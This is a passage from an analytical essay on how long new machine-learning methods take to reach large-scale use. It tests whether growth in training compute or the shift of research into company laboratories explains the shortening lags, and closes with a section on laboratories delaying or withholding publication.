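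Mamba's fixed memory still can't hold everything. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., Nvidia, 2024) found that pure Mamba models with 8 billion parameters did poorly at tasks such as looking up a number in a long list of names. A hybrid with a few attention layers did better on average than a pure transformer. AI21 Labs had already released such a hybrid, Jamba, in March 2024, with 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Jamba came out 29 months after S4 and four months after Mamba.

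Larger models then adopted linear attention. The Chinese company MiniMax used it in a 456-billion-parameter model in January 2025 and in that model's successor, M1, in June, but returned to ordinary attention for its next model, M2. According to *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, MiniMax said it switched back because linear attention, though it had seemed to work on ordinary prompts, was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

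Other developers kept using linear attention in an improved form. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has three layers of Gated DeltaNet for every layer of attention. Plain linear attention only adds to its memory, so old and new entries blur together. Gated DeltaNet looks up what the memory holds for the new key, overwrites part of it, and lets everything else fade at a rate that depends on the token. A month later, Moonshot introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which sets a separate fading rate for each memory channel.

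Several large models now use these layers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, uses mostly Mamba-2 layers and only a few attention layers. It generates text about twice as fast as a Qwen model of similar size and quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest known example with 2.8 trillion parameters, appeared 57 months after S4 and just over six years after the 2020 paper on linear attention.

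Even Kimi K3 probably doesn't meet the factor-of-ten rule. With about 50 billion active parameters, it would have needed about 170 trillion training tokens, 11 times as many as Kimi K2 used, to reach a tenth of Grok 4's training compute. Companies with bigger training runs may use such layers without having said so, but no model with them is publicly known to meet the rule.

The delay has ended, to the extent that it has, mostly because of repairs to the method. Mamba made the memory selective about what it keeps, the delta rule allowed stored information to be overwritten, and hybrids used attention for exact recall. New GPU software made Mamba's change practical. Demand for models that can process very long texts gave developers a reason to try the method again, but MiniMax's retreat from it suggests that this demand was not enough while the method still had faults.

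### How the slow cases compare

The table compares the three cases with the transformer and the LSTM. The second column of dates gives each method's first use in a large model or product. This standard is looser because no single rule fits all five methods.

| Method | First working paper | First large use | Lag | Later spread | What mainly ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | November 1997 | Google's translation network, September 2014 | 17 years | Google's products, 2015 and 2016 | Left to the sections on causes |
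| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 20 months | Standard for large language models from September 2019 | Left to the sections on causes |
| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 4 years | Standard for large open-weight models in 2025, after 8 years | Better software, then repairs to the method |
| RLHF | June 2017 | InstructGPT as OpenAI's default, January 2022 | 4.6 years | ChatGPT, November 2022, after 5.4 years | More compute, through better base models |
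| State-space layers | October 2021 | Jamba, March 2024 | 2.4 years | Several large hybrids by 2026, after 4 to 5 years | Repairs to the method |

The transformer was the quickest of these post-2012 foundations to reach large-scale use. Attention was also quick, going from RNNsearch to Google's translation system in two years. But anyone who takes the transformer's lag as typical of the period will underestimate by a factor of two or three how long new foundations take.

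The slow cases still took far less time than the LSTM, which supports the claim that lags have shortened. Right truncation weakens that support, because the table would omit any recent method that will take as long as the LSTM did to reach large-scale use. The comparison also includes only two older methods, and backpropagation's lag depends heavily on the choice of end point.

The transformer and RLHF make a cleaner comparison, because they were published on the same day and both came from well-funded laboratories. The transformer was in a mass-market product, Bing, after 22 months, while RLHF took 65 months to reach one. The date of publication can't explain this threefold difference, which came from what each method still needed. The transformer could improve a search engine almost at once, but RLHF had to wait for a language model good enough to be worth correcting.

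## Testing computing power as the explanation

RLHF could not be used at scale until there were stronger language models, which took more compute to train. The computing-power explanation is that long lags generally arise in a similar way, because researchers publish some methods before any computer can run them at the size where they become useful.

### What the explanation predicts

Suppose a method clearly beats its predecessor only in training runs above some size C*, and developers first reach that size in year T. If researchers publish the method in an earlier year P, a lack of compute delays its large-scale use by T − P years. It causes no delay if they publish the method after T.

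Scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with training compute, should therefore take longer to reach large-scale use if they are published before training runs are large enough to benefit from them. A method that helps equally at every size has a very low C*, so it should spread as soon as developers trust it. Lags should also be shorter when compute grows faster. If training compute must double n times to reach the necessary level and each doubling takes d months, the wait is n × d months.

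A lag can also be short because the method was invented only after computers could run it at scale. A series of short recent lags could simply mean that researchers now invent methods for computers that already exist.

### The growth of training compute

The largest training run in the original transformer paper used about 2.3×10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used about 3.1×10^23, roughly 13,500 times as much, or 13.7 doublings. The growth rates that Sevilla and colleagues estimated imply very different lengths of time for this increase.

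| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time for 13.7 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Milestone systems before 2010 | 23 years |
| 10 months | Unusually large models, late 2015 to 2022 | 11 years |
| 6 months | Most milestone systems after 2010 | 7 years |
| 2.6 months | Actual interval, June 2017 to May 2020 | 3 years |

The first row is uncertain because the estimate for the years before 2010 is based on only 19 systems. Sevilla and colleagues give a range of 17 to 29 months for the doubling time, which would put the prediction between 19 and 33 years. Estimates for recent years also differ. They cite one analysis that found compute doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018, and another that found it took more than two years to double from 2018 to 2020. They attribute the difference to small samples that mixed ordinary models with a new class of very large ones, which companies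 began to train in late 2015 with 10 to 100 times the usual compute.

If computing power has recently doubled every six months, faster growth accounts for 16 of the 20 years between the old prediction and the actual lag. Higher spending on transformers explains the other four. The original transformer was a cheap experiment, and about eight of the 13.7 doublings brought transformers up to the existing record for computing power, set by Google's LSTM translation system. The other five and a half raised the record to GPT-3's level. At six months each, those would take 33 months, close to the actual 35.

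Even five and a half doublings may be an overestimate. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Lyzhov that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, the year the transformer came out. A company could therefore have trained a language model nearly as large as GPT-3 that year if it had thought the result worth the money.

Cheaper chips contributed little. The training compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, according to a figure Barnett cites, or about 2.1-fold over 35 months. The rest of the increase, a factor of roughly 6,300, came from using more chips for longer. The original transformer run took eight GPUs for 3.5 days, or 672 GPU-hours. At an illustrative price of one dollar per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $700, and a run 6,300 times as expensive would cost about $4 million. A large company can easily increase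 its spending that much in three years. Another 6,300-fold increase would bring the cost to more than $25 billion, so the transformer's path to GPT-3 is a poor guide to methods that start out as expensive experiments.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the older methods, using Epoch AI's compute figures.

| Method | Original run | Later run | Doublings | Months between runs | Months per doubling |
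|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 6.7×10^8 FLOP, October 1986 | AlexNet, about 5×10^17 FLOP, September 2012 | 29 | 311 | 11 |
| LSTM | 3.2×10^13 FLOP, November 1997 | Google's translation network, 5.6×10^19 FLOP, September 2014 | 21 | 202 | 10 |
| Transformer | 2.3×10^19 FLOP, June 2017 | GPT-3, 3.1×10^23 FLOP, May 2020 | 14 | 35 | 2.6 |

The transformer went through half as many doublings in computing power as backpropagation, and each took about a quarter of the time. Both differences shortened its lag, which fits the explanation. But the old trend of one doubling every 20 months overestimates backpropagation's lag. It would have put AlexNet 49 years after the 1986 paper, when the actual interval was 26. This is probably because developers who adopt a method at scale spend far more than is typical.

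The table also lists the computing power developers used, which may be much more than they needed. A smaller network than AlexNet might have won the ImageNet contest, or an easier contest, some years earlier. To find a method's C*, somebody has to train both it and the older method at several sizes and compare the results.

### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

Gundlach and colleagues did this for the LSTM and the transformer. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. (The figures here come from a later revision of their 2025 paper.)

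They assumed that even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. For the best models at each level of compute C, in FLOP, the loss above that floor closely followed a power law:

- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The exponents matter most here. Ten times as much compute cuts the transformer's remaining loss by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. If a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM that had matched its loss needs about 24 times its own previous compute to match it again. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss therefore grows by a factor of 2.4.

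The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10^15 FLOP. It needed 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to estimate a 77-fold gap at the compute levels of 2017. Sanderson and colleagues found a similar gap using the translation results in the original transformer paper, where the base transformer matched or beat a system trained with 23 times as much compute, and the large one performed about as well as a group of convolutional networks trained with 52 times as much.

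Most other improvements gave a gain that hardly changed with size. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, including SwiGLU and rotary position embedding, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093. In separate tests on a model with 3.6 million parameters, they measured what each change was worth:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
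|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each layer's main operation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position embedding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of the older GeLU function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from the LSTM, gives a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The paper's analogy is putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much of the progress since then came from engines.

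They found one other scale-dependent improvement, in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) advised spending most additional compute on parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind recommended increasing both in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two rules give similar results in small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs grow.

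Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, efficiency rose by a factor of 352 through the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, 3.7 through the new rule for dividing compute, and 2.6 through everything else. Multiplied together, these factors make current methods about 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM. The transformer and the new rule, the two scale-dependent changes, account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically.

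### When the transformer's compute arrived

By our calculation, the two fitted curves cross at about 10^13 FLOP, which is roughly where the transformer's advantage begins. The record run in the 1997 LSTM paper used only about three times that much. If somebody had published the transformer that year, it would have had little or no advantage over the LSTM in any training run feasible at the time.

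By 10^15 FLOP, however, the transformer already needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line reaches 2×10^14 FLOP in 2010, and AlexNet used hundreds of times 10^15 FLOP in 2012. Compute had therefore stopped being an obstacle to the transformer around 2010 or soon after, at least five years before its publication, so the transformer did not have to wait for T.

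On this reading, computing power explains why the transformer's lag could be short, but not why GPT-2 came 20 months after the transformer paper and GPT-3 came 35 months after it. The transformer's three years and backpropagation's 26 would also measure different things, because much of backpropagation's lag may have been a wait for hardware, while the transformer's was the time people took to test, enlarge and pay for a method that already worked.

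The crossing point is only a rough guide, because it is a thousandth the size of the smallest run used in the fits and may differ between tasks. Sanderson and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which the LSTM was more efficient at small sizes, so the advantage there began at a larger size.

### Objections to the scaling experiments

The extrapolation upwards is much longer, reaching 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which we estimate is roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest run in the study. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain across that range, so this qualitative result is more reliable than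 any single estimate of the total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap. They also followed a good 2017 recipe for training the LSTM, which passed errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each text. But two other choices probably understate the transformer's practical advantage. The texts were very short, and compute was measured in FLOP, which doesn't reflect how slowly an LSTM runs on a GPU because it has to process tokens in order.

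Earlier studies disagree about whether a new design changes the exponent. Two that Gundlach and colleagues cite, one of them on translation, found little difference between designs, while the speech study found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs.

Another objection is that these experiments leave out most of what improved. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better training data has contributed far more to progress than nearly all recent changes to the models themselves. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data, and they suggest that this is one reason their total falls short of an earlier estimate of 22,000.

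The compute needed for a given capability also seems to have fallen faster than the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply. If most improvements help only in larger training runs, it should fall slowly, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate includes gains from later stages of training, which Gundlach and colleagues excluded. Small models can also be trained on the output of larger ones, so part of the fall may depend on another developer's much larger training run.

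### Whether scale-dependent methods wait longer

If methods that help mainly in large runs have to wait for compute, their lags should be longer than those of methods that help at any size. Sanderson and colleagues sorted methods into these two groups and estimated their compute-equivalent gains. The next table adds adoption dates, some of them from earlier tables. In multi-query attention, all of a layer's attention heads share one set of keys and values.

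| Method | Helps mainly in large runs? | Estimated gain | Published | First large use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20 to 50 | June 2017 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 20 |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 7 to 11 | January 2017 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 48 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 4.8 to 7 | April 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 13 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | About 1 | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 |
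| Layer normalization | No | 1.67 | July 2016 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 31 |
| Rotary position embedding | No | 1.7 | February 2021 | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1, but 2 to 4 times faster | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 |

The median lag is about 24 months for the scale-dependent methods and 14 for the others. The computing-power explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but seven methods are too few to establish one, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Two of the scale-dependent methods, the transformer and mixture of experts, are also foundations, which developers adopt slowly for other reasons. Without them, the lags are 13 and 29 months for the scale-dependent methods and 9, 14 and 31 months for the others, which is no meaningful difference.

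The results for single methods in Sanderson and colleagues' small models suggest that the groups themselves are doubtful. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

| Method tested | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
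| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embedding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Neither of the first two methods reached the point where it saved compute. The methods that supposedly help at any size lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size. If that continued, their gains would soon vanish, yet developers of far larger models still use rotary embedding. Two model sizes are too few to distinguish a trend from an accident of the setup. The researchers also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before the models had finished learning, because they could not afford longer runs.

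Multi-query attention shows another problem with the grouping. Its main benefit is faster text generation, about 12 times faster in one part of the original translation model, which becomes more valuable as models grow and more people use them. A lack of users can therefore delay the adoption of such a method even when the compute to train models with it already exists.

Training contests suggest that many components work in models of different sizes. The Modded NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon emerged, also has a version with a larger model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that most of the progress on that version came from scaling up innovations that had already worked on the small model. But both models are tiny by commercial standards.

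### Compute to discover a method and compute to benefit from it

People often read Barnett's compute estimates as evidence against the importance of compute. For each of the 36 innovations he studied, he added up the compute used in the training runs reported in the paper behind it. About half of the papers used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP in total.

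A quarter of the innovations used a negligible amount of compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The tests of PTD-P, a scheme for dividing a model among GPUs, used the equivalent of about 1,500 A100 chips. Of the 27 innovations that required substantial training, only ten or eleven used less compute than GPT-2.

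The compute used to develop each innovation has also been rising, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. But the training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The experiments behind a new method are therefore using less compute relative to the models that might adopt it.

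Barnett notes that these figures are lower bounds on what researchers spent, because papers rarely report failed experiments. The figures also leave out most of the later tests of whether a method still works in large models. For Muon, these included Moonshot's scaling experiments and a trial model with 53 billion parameters. A developer has to pay for such tests before risking an expensive training run.

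Computing power can explain a long lag only if a method takes little compute to discover and much more to benefit from. If inventing a method took as much compute as using it at scale, nobody could publish it early, and its lag would be close to zero. GPT-3 used almost 8,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper. Barnett's results therefore count against the view that restricting compute would stop people from inventing new methods, but they don't show that methods can be used at scale as soon as someone has invented them.

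Andrej Karpathy's rerun of a 1989 network is stronger evidence against compute as the only constraint. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the small convolutional network by backpropagation to read handwritten postcode digits. *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022) describes how Karpathy rebuilt it. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on his laptop. His copy misread about 4.1% of the test digits, slightly fewer than the original.

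He then kept the same training digits and about the same network size but added ideas from later decades, including AdamW, a better loss function, small random shifts of the images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error rate fell to about 1.6%. This version needed roughly three times as many passes through the data, so the three days of training in 1989 would have become more than a week, which was still feasible for LeCun's team.

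So some of the ideas developed since 1989 would have helped immediately on the hardware of the time, and were missing because nobody had discovered them yet. However, Karpathy chose these ideas with 33 years of hindsight, and recognising digits in images of 16 by 16 pixels is an easy task. The rerun does not show whether the same ideas would have made a network like AlexNet practical on the computers of 1989. That seems very unlikely, since training on them was 3,000 times slower than on a laptop.

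### Recent gains with less compute than expected

The newest evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, at most a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

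backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that the company later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that the strongest models had used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Some of Kaplan's numbers show gains that a larger first stage of training (pretraining) cannot explain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different texts, but both comparisons are within one company. The improvement came largely from reinforcement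 learning, which also uses compute.

Part of an efficiency gain measured between two generations of models can still come from growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and another with 3×10^25 FLOP and newer methods the next. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead tests the new methods at 10^25 FLOP, the old methods need only 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match them, so the gain is 2.5 times. The difference between the two gains depends on the larger training run. Davidson expects this difference to be small when companies compare successive models every few months, but it becomes large when someone compares today's models with the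 LSTM, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

Kaplan didn't say which methods produced the gains or when researchers first described them, so we can't calculate lags from the disclosure. It does suggest that the adoption of recent methods has not depended on ever larger training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3, and a frontier developer can use any new method with a C* below 10^26 FLOP as soon as it trusts the method.

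Methods that help only in still larger training runs would not be adopted until such runs were feasible, and they would be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who tested such a method only on small models would probably discard it, and the records would list it among the many failures.

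## Testing industry laboratories as the explanation

The second explanation for shorter lags is that developers hear of a method, trust it and risk an expensive training run on it sooner when its inventors work for the same company. Computing power alone doesn't explain why companies took up the transformer within two years of the paper, because developers still had to take these steps.

### What the explanation predicts

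When a university group invents a method, someone at a company has to notice the paper, rewrite the code for the company's software and chips, and repeat the experiments at a larger scale. They must then persuade managers to pay for a large training run, and a product team must make the resulting model cheap enough to serve to customers. A company that employs the inventors can skip some of this work. The inventors know which settings matter and which experiments failed, their code already runs on the company's chips, and they work for the same company as the product team.

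If industry laboratories shortened the lags, methods from companies should reach large-scale use sooner than methods from universities, and the company that invented a method should usually be the first to use it at that scale. Average lags should also have fallen as companies came to invent a larger share of methods, even if neither company methods nor university methods spread faster than before.

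### The move of AI research into companies

For decades, universities and companies divided AI research between them. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the end of that arrangement to a small number of companies with more data, more computing power and more skilled staff than universities have. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson documented the change in *Science* in 2023, in an article that MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces. These are some of their figures:

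| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models | 11% in 2010 | 96% in 2021 |
| Share of new North American AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% in 2004 | Almost 70% in 2020 |
| Share of papers at leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 |
| How often companies, alone or with universities, had the best result on 20 benchmarks | 62% of the time before 2017 | 91% since 2020 |

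Companies have kept their lead in building models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, attributes 87 of the 95 models from 2025 to companies and one to a university. Most of the others were collaborations between companies and universities. Universities still produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11% for companies.

The shift of new AI PhDs into industry has partly reversed. In the United States and Canada, the share who joined companies peaked at 77% in 2022, according to *AI in Academia* (2026), and fell to about 63% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026). The number of new PhDs grew by 22% in those two years, and universities took all of the increase.

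Lags seem to have shortened in the same years that companies took over building large models. But training compute also grew fastest in those years, so we can't tell from the timing alone which change mattered.

### Whose methods large models use

Cottier and colleagues counted how often large language models use methods from particular companies. They listed 26 innovations and looked for each one in the published descriptions of the ten largest documented models as of June 2023.

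| Company | Innovations | Uses in the ten models | Uses per innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Google has the highest total because it invented more of the methods on the list. For each company, the average method appears in about four of the ten models.

These counts support the industry explanation less strongly than they appear to, because Cottier and colleagues left out every method whose inventors all worked at universities. The Adam optimizer is missing, for example, although its variants were standard in large language models for years. The list therefore can't show whether company methods do better than university methods. Cottier and colleagues also credit some joint work to companies. They count layer normalization as Google's, although two of its three inventors were at the University of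 Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google. They call their choices of innovations and models somewhat arbitrary.

OpenAI built none of the ten models, so all 19 uses of its methods were by other developers. Google built one, PaLM, which can account for at most 14 of the 55 uses of Google's methods, so at least 41 were in other developers' models. Three of those models, however, came from DeepMind, which had the same parent company. Most of this adoption was through published papers, and the adopting companies had to take many of the steps that an in-house team is supposed to skip.

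### Lags for company and university methods

Barnett's catalogue attributes 29 of its 36 innovations to companies and seven to universities. According to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, about 20% of AI papers in 2020 had an author at a company. If that share held for the whole period, a paper from a company was roughly 17 times as likely as any other paper to supply a method for Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3.

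Much of this gap probably arises because companies and universities study different topics. The OECD essay describes companies as specialising in computer vision, language and the infrastructure for very large models, while universities cover a wider range of topics, many of which have no use in a language model. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues. The ratio measures whether developers adopt a method at all, not how long they take to adopt it.

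We compared how old each method was when the model that used it came out, counting to July 2024 for methods in Llama 3 and to December 2024 for those found only in DeepSeek-V3. The median age is 4.8 years for the university methods and 2.3 years for the company methods. For the five methods that DeepSeek invented itself, the median is half a year.

The explanation predicts this order, but the evidence is weak. Every age is measured to the same end date, so a method's age depends only on when it was published. Two of the company methods have an age of zero because they first appeared in the report on the model that used them. The ages of the seven university methods range from two months to almost 11 years, so replacing one or two of them could change their median substantially.

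The 12 components whose first large model we identified earlier allow a better test, because their lags end on different dates.

| Origin and first user | Components, with lag in months | Median lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Company that invented the method | Multi-head latent attention (0), DeepSeekMoE (4), auxiliary-loss-free load balancing (4), SwiGLU (26) | 4 |
| A different company | Grouped-query attention (2), multi-token prediction (8), rotary position embedding (14), memory-efficient attention (14) | 11 |
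| Invented at a university | FlashAttention (9), context parallelism (9), RMSNorm (26), warp specialization (130) | 17.5 |

The medians again fall in the predicted order, but that order depends on a few entries. Three of the four methods in the first row came from DeepSeek and are on the list because we started from DeepSeek's models. The university median depends on warp specialization, which spent part of its 130 months in a different field. Without the three DeepSeek methods and warp specialization, the median is 14 months for company methods and nine for university methods, the reverse of the predicted order.

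Right truncation distorts the comparison too, since all three DeepSeek methods date from 2024. Comparing methods published at about the same time removes most of this problem:

- RMSNorm came from a university in October 2019 and SwiGLU from Google in February 2020. Both took 26 months.
- Memory-efficient attention came from Google in December 2021 and FlashAttention from a university in May 2022. Meta's LLaMA was the first large model to use either, after 14 months for Google's method and nine for the university's.
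- Grouped-query attention came from Google in May 2023 and context parallelism from a university in October 2023. Meta was again the first user of both, after two months and nine months.

One pair is a tie, one favours the university and one favours the company. Meta was the company that benefited in the last two, although it had invented none of the four methods. Meta's researchers also published multi-token prediction in April 2024, but the first large model known to use it was another company's, DeepSeek-V3.

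The eight company methods in the table have a median lag of six months, 11.5 months less than the university methods. Even if that difference is real, going from companies inventing none of the field's methods to inventing all of them would have shortened the typical lag by about a year, while the lags of the LSTM and the transformer differ by more than 15 years. However, this calculation is based on components, and an in-house team might save more time on a method that requires rebuilding the whole model.

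### Foundations from companies and universities

Five foundations from after 2012 give a rough idea of whether it does.

| Method | Inventors' employer | First large use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 20 |
| Attention in a recurrent network | Universities | Google's translation system | 24 |
| State-space layers (S4) | Stanford University | AI21 Labs' Jamba | 29 |
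| Sparse mixture of experts | Google | Google's Switch Transformer | 48 |
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's InstructGPT models | 55 |

The university methods took 24 and 29 months to reach large-scale use, and the company methods took 20, 48 and 55. These five are not a random sample, and the figure for state-space layers is lenient because it counts Jamba, which was much smaller than the largest models of its day, as large-scale use. Still, mixture of experts and RLHF each took at least four years, even though the companies that invented them could pay for large training runs and employed people who understood the methods. Mixture of experts needed better software and RLHF needed better language models, and employing the inventors was not enough to get either.

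Google published the transformer, the usual example of a company moving quickly from paper to use, but OpenAI trained the first one within a factor of ten of the record training run (GPT-2, not Google's BERT) and the first far beyond the record (GPT-3). Microsoft also put BERT into Bing six months before Google announced it for its own search engine.

Although Google had the inventors, the chips, the money and the world's most popular search engine, other companies were first by both measures. According to Cottier and colleagues, Google's laboratories had led in the size of training runs for much of the 2010s, so Google could have afforded a run of GPT-2's size. OpenAI seems to have been more willing to bet on a larger language model. Google arguably did more to shorten the transformer's lag by publishing the paper than by employing the inventors, because publication let several companies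 try the method at once.

Convolutional networks are the main counterexample from before 2012. The network that learned to read handwritten postcodes in 1989 came from Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the telephone company AT&T. AT&T had engineers to develop the method and banks to sell it to, and its cheque readers went into service about seven years later. The route from laboratory to product was fairly direct, which largely fits the explanation.

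But AlexNet, which used the same method, came another 16 years later. It came from the University of Toronto, and Cottier and colleagues note that none of its inventors gave a company affiliation on the original paper. Bell Labs could shorten the path to a product that the computers of the 1990s could run, but it could not supply the GPUs and million labelled photographs that AlexNet relied on.

FlashAttention came from a university and reached large-scale use nine months after publication. A university origin therefore need not slow a method down much, at least when engineers can test it with few resources. Muon, which came from a public contest, was adopted just as quickly.

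The companies that use a method at scale do matter, since all the large models in these comparisons came from companies. A university usually can't pay for a frontier training run, and it doesn't run a search engine that a new method could improve. It is therefore more plausible that methods spread faster once several rich companies can use them, wherever the methods come from. This weaker version of the industry explanation overlaps heavily with the computing-power explanation, because much of what those companies contributed was a willingness to buy chips. It also depends on companies being able to read about one another's methods, which has become harder.

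### Delayed and withheld publication

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules. The main change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often also had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

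ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that some DeepMind papers were never published, including work with sensitive details of Google's Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back findings that its own models performed worse than others, and findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that researchers learned early under the new process which work they could publish. All of these accounts are based on the same newspaper report, which relied on current and former staff.

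Younger companies publish even less. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI start-ups that had reached a valuation above $1 billion by 2025. They counted a paper or preprint only if its first or corresponding author worked for the company. In August, 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* that more than half of the companies had no such papers or preprints. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

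The search left out blog posts and technical reports, where many of these companies describe their work, so it overstates their secrecy. It also excluded Google, Meta and other companies that are not start-ups. But the people 许 interviewed saw a clear motive for secrecy. Nur Ahmed, who co-wrote the *Science* article, pointed out that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta called the transformer paper a cautionary tale, because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid Google for it.

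Companies also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited AI papers, falling from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024 by Stanford HAI's count, even as their share of notable models grew. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026). That dispute concerns tests of finished models, but it could also affect what outsiders learn about the methods inside them.

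An embargo makes measured lags too short. Suppose a company gets a method working in January and trains a large model with it in October. If the company publishes the paper in January, the lag is nine months, the median for the components above. If it holds the paper back until July, the lag is three months, although the work took just as long. A rival that needs nine months after reading the paper to train its own large model with the method will then finish the following April instead of in October. The rival's measured lag is still nine months, but 15 months have passed since the method first worked.

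Methods that a company never publishes are harder to account for. If the company used them quickly, leaving them out makes adoption look slower than it is. If another group reinvents such a method two years later and publishes it, the measured lag is two years too short.

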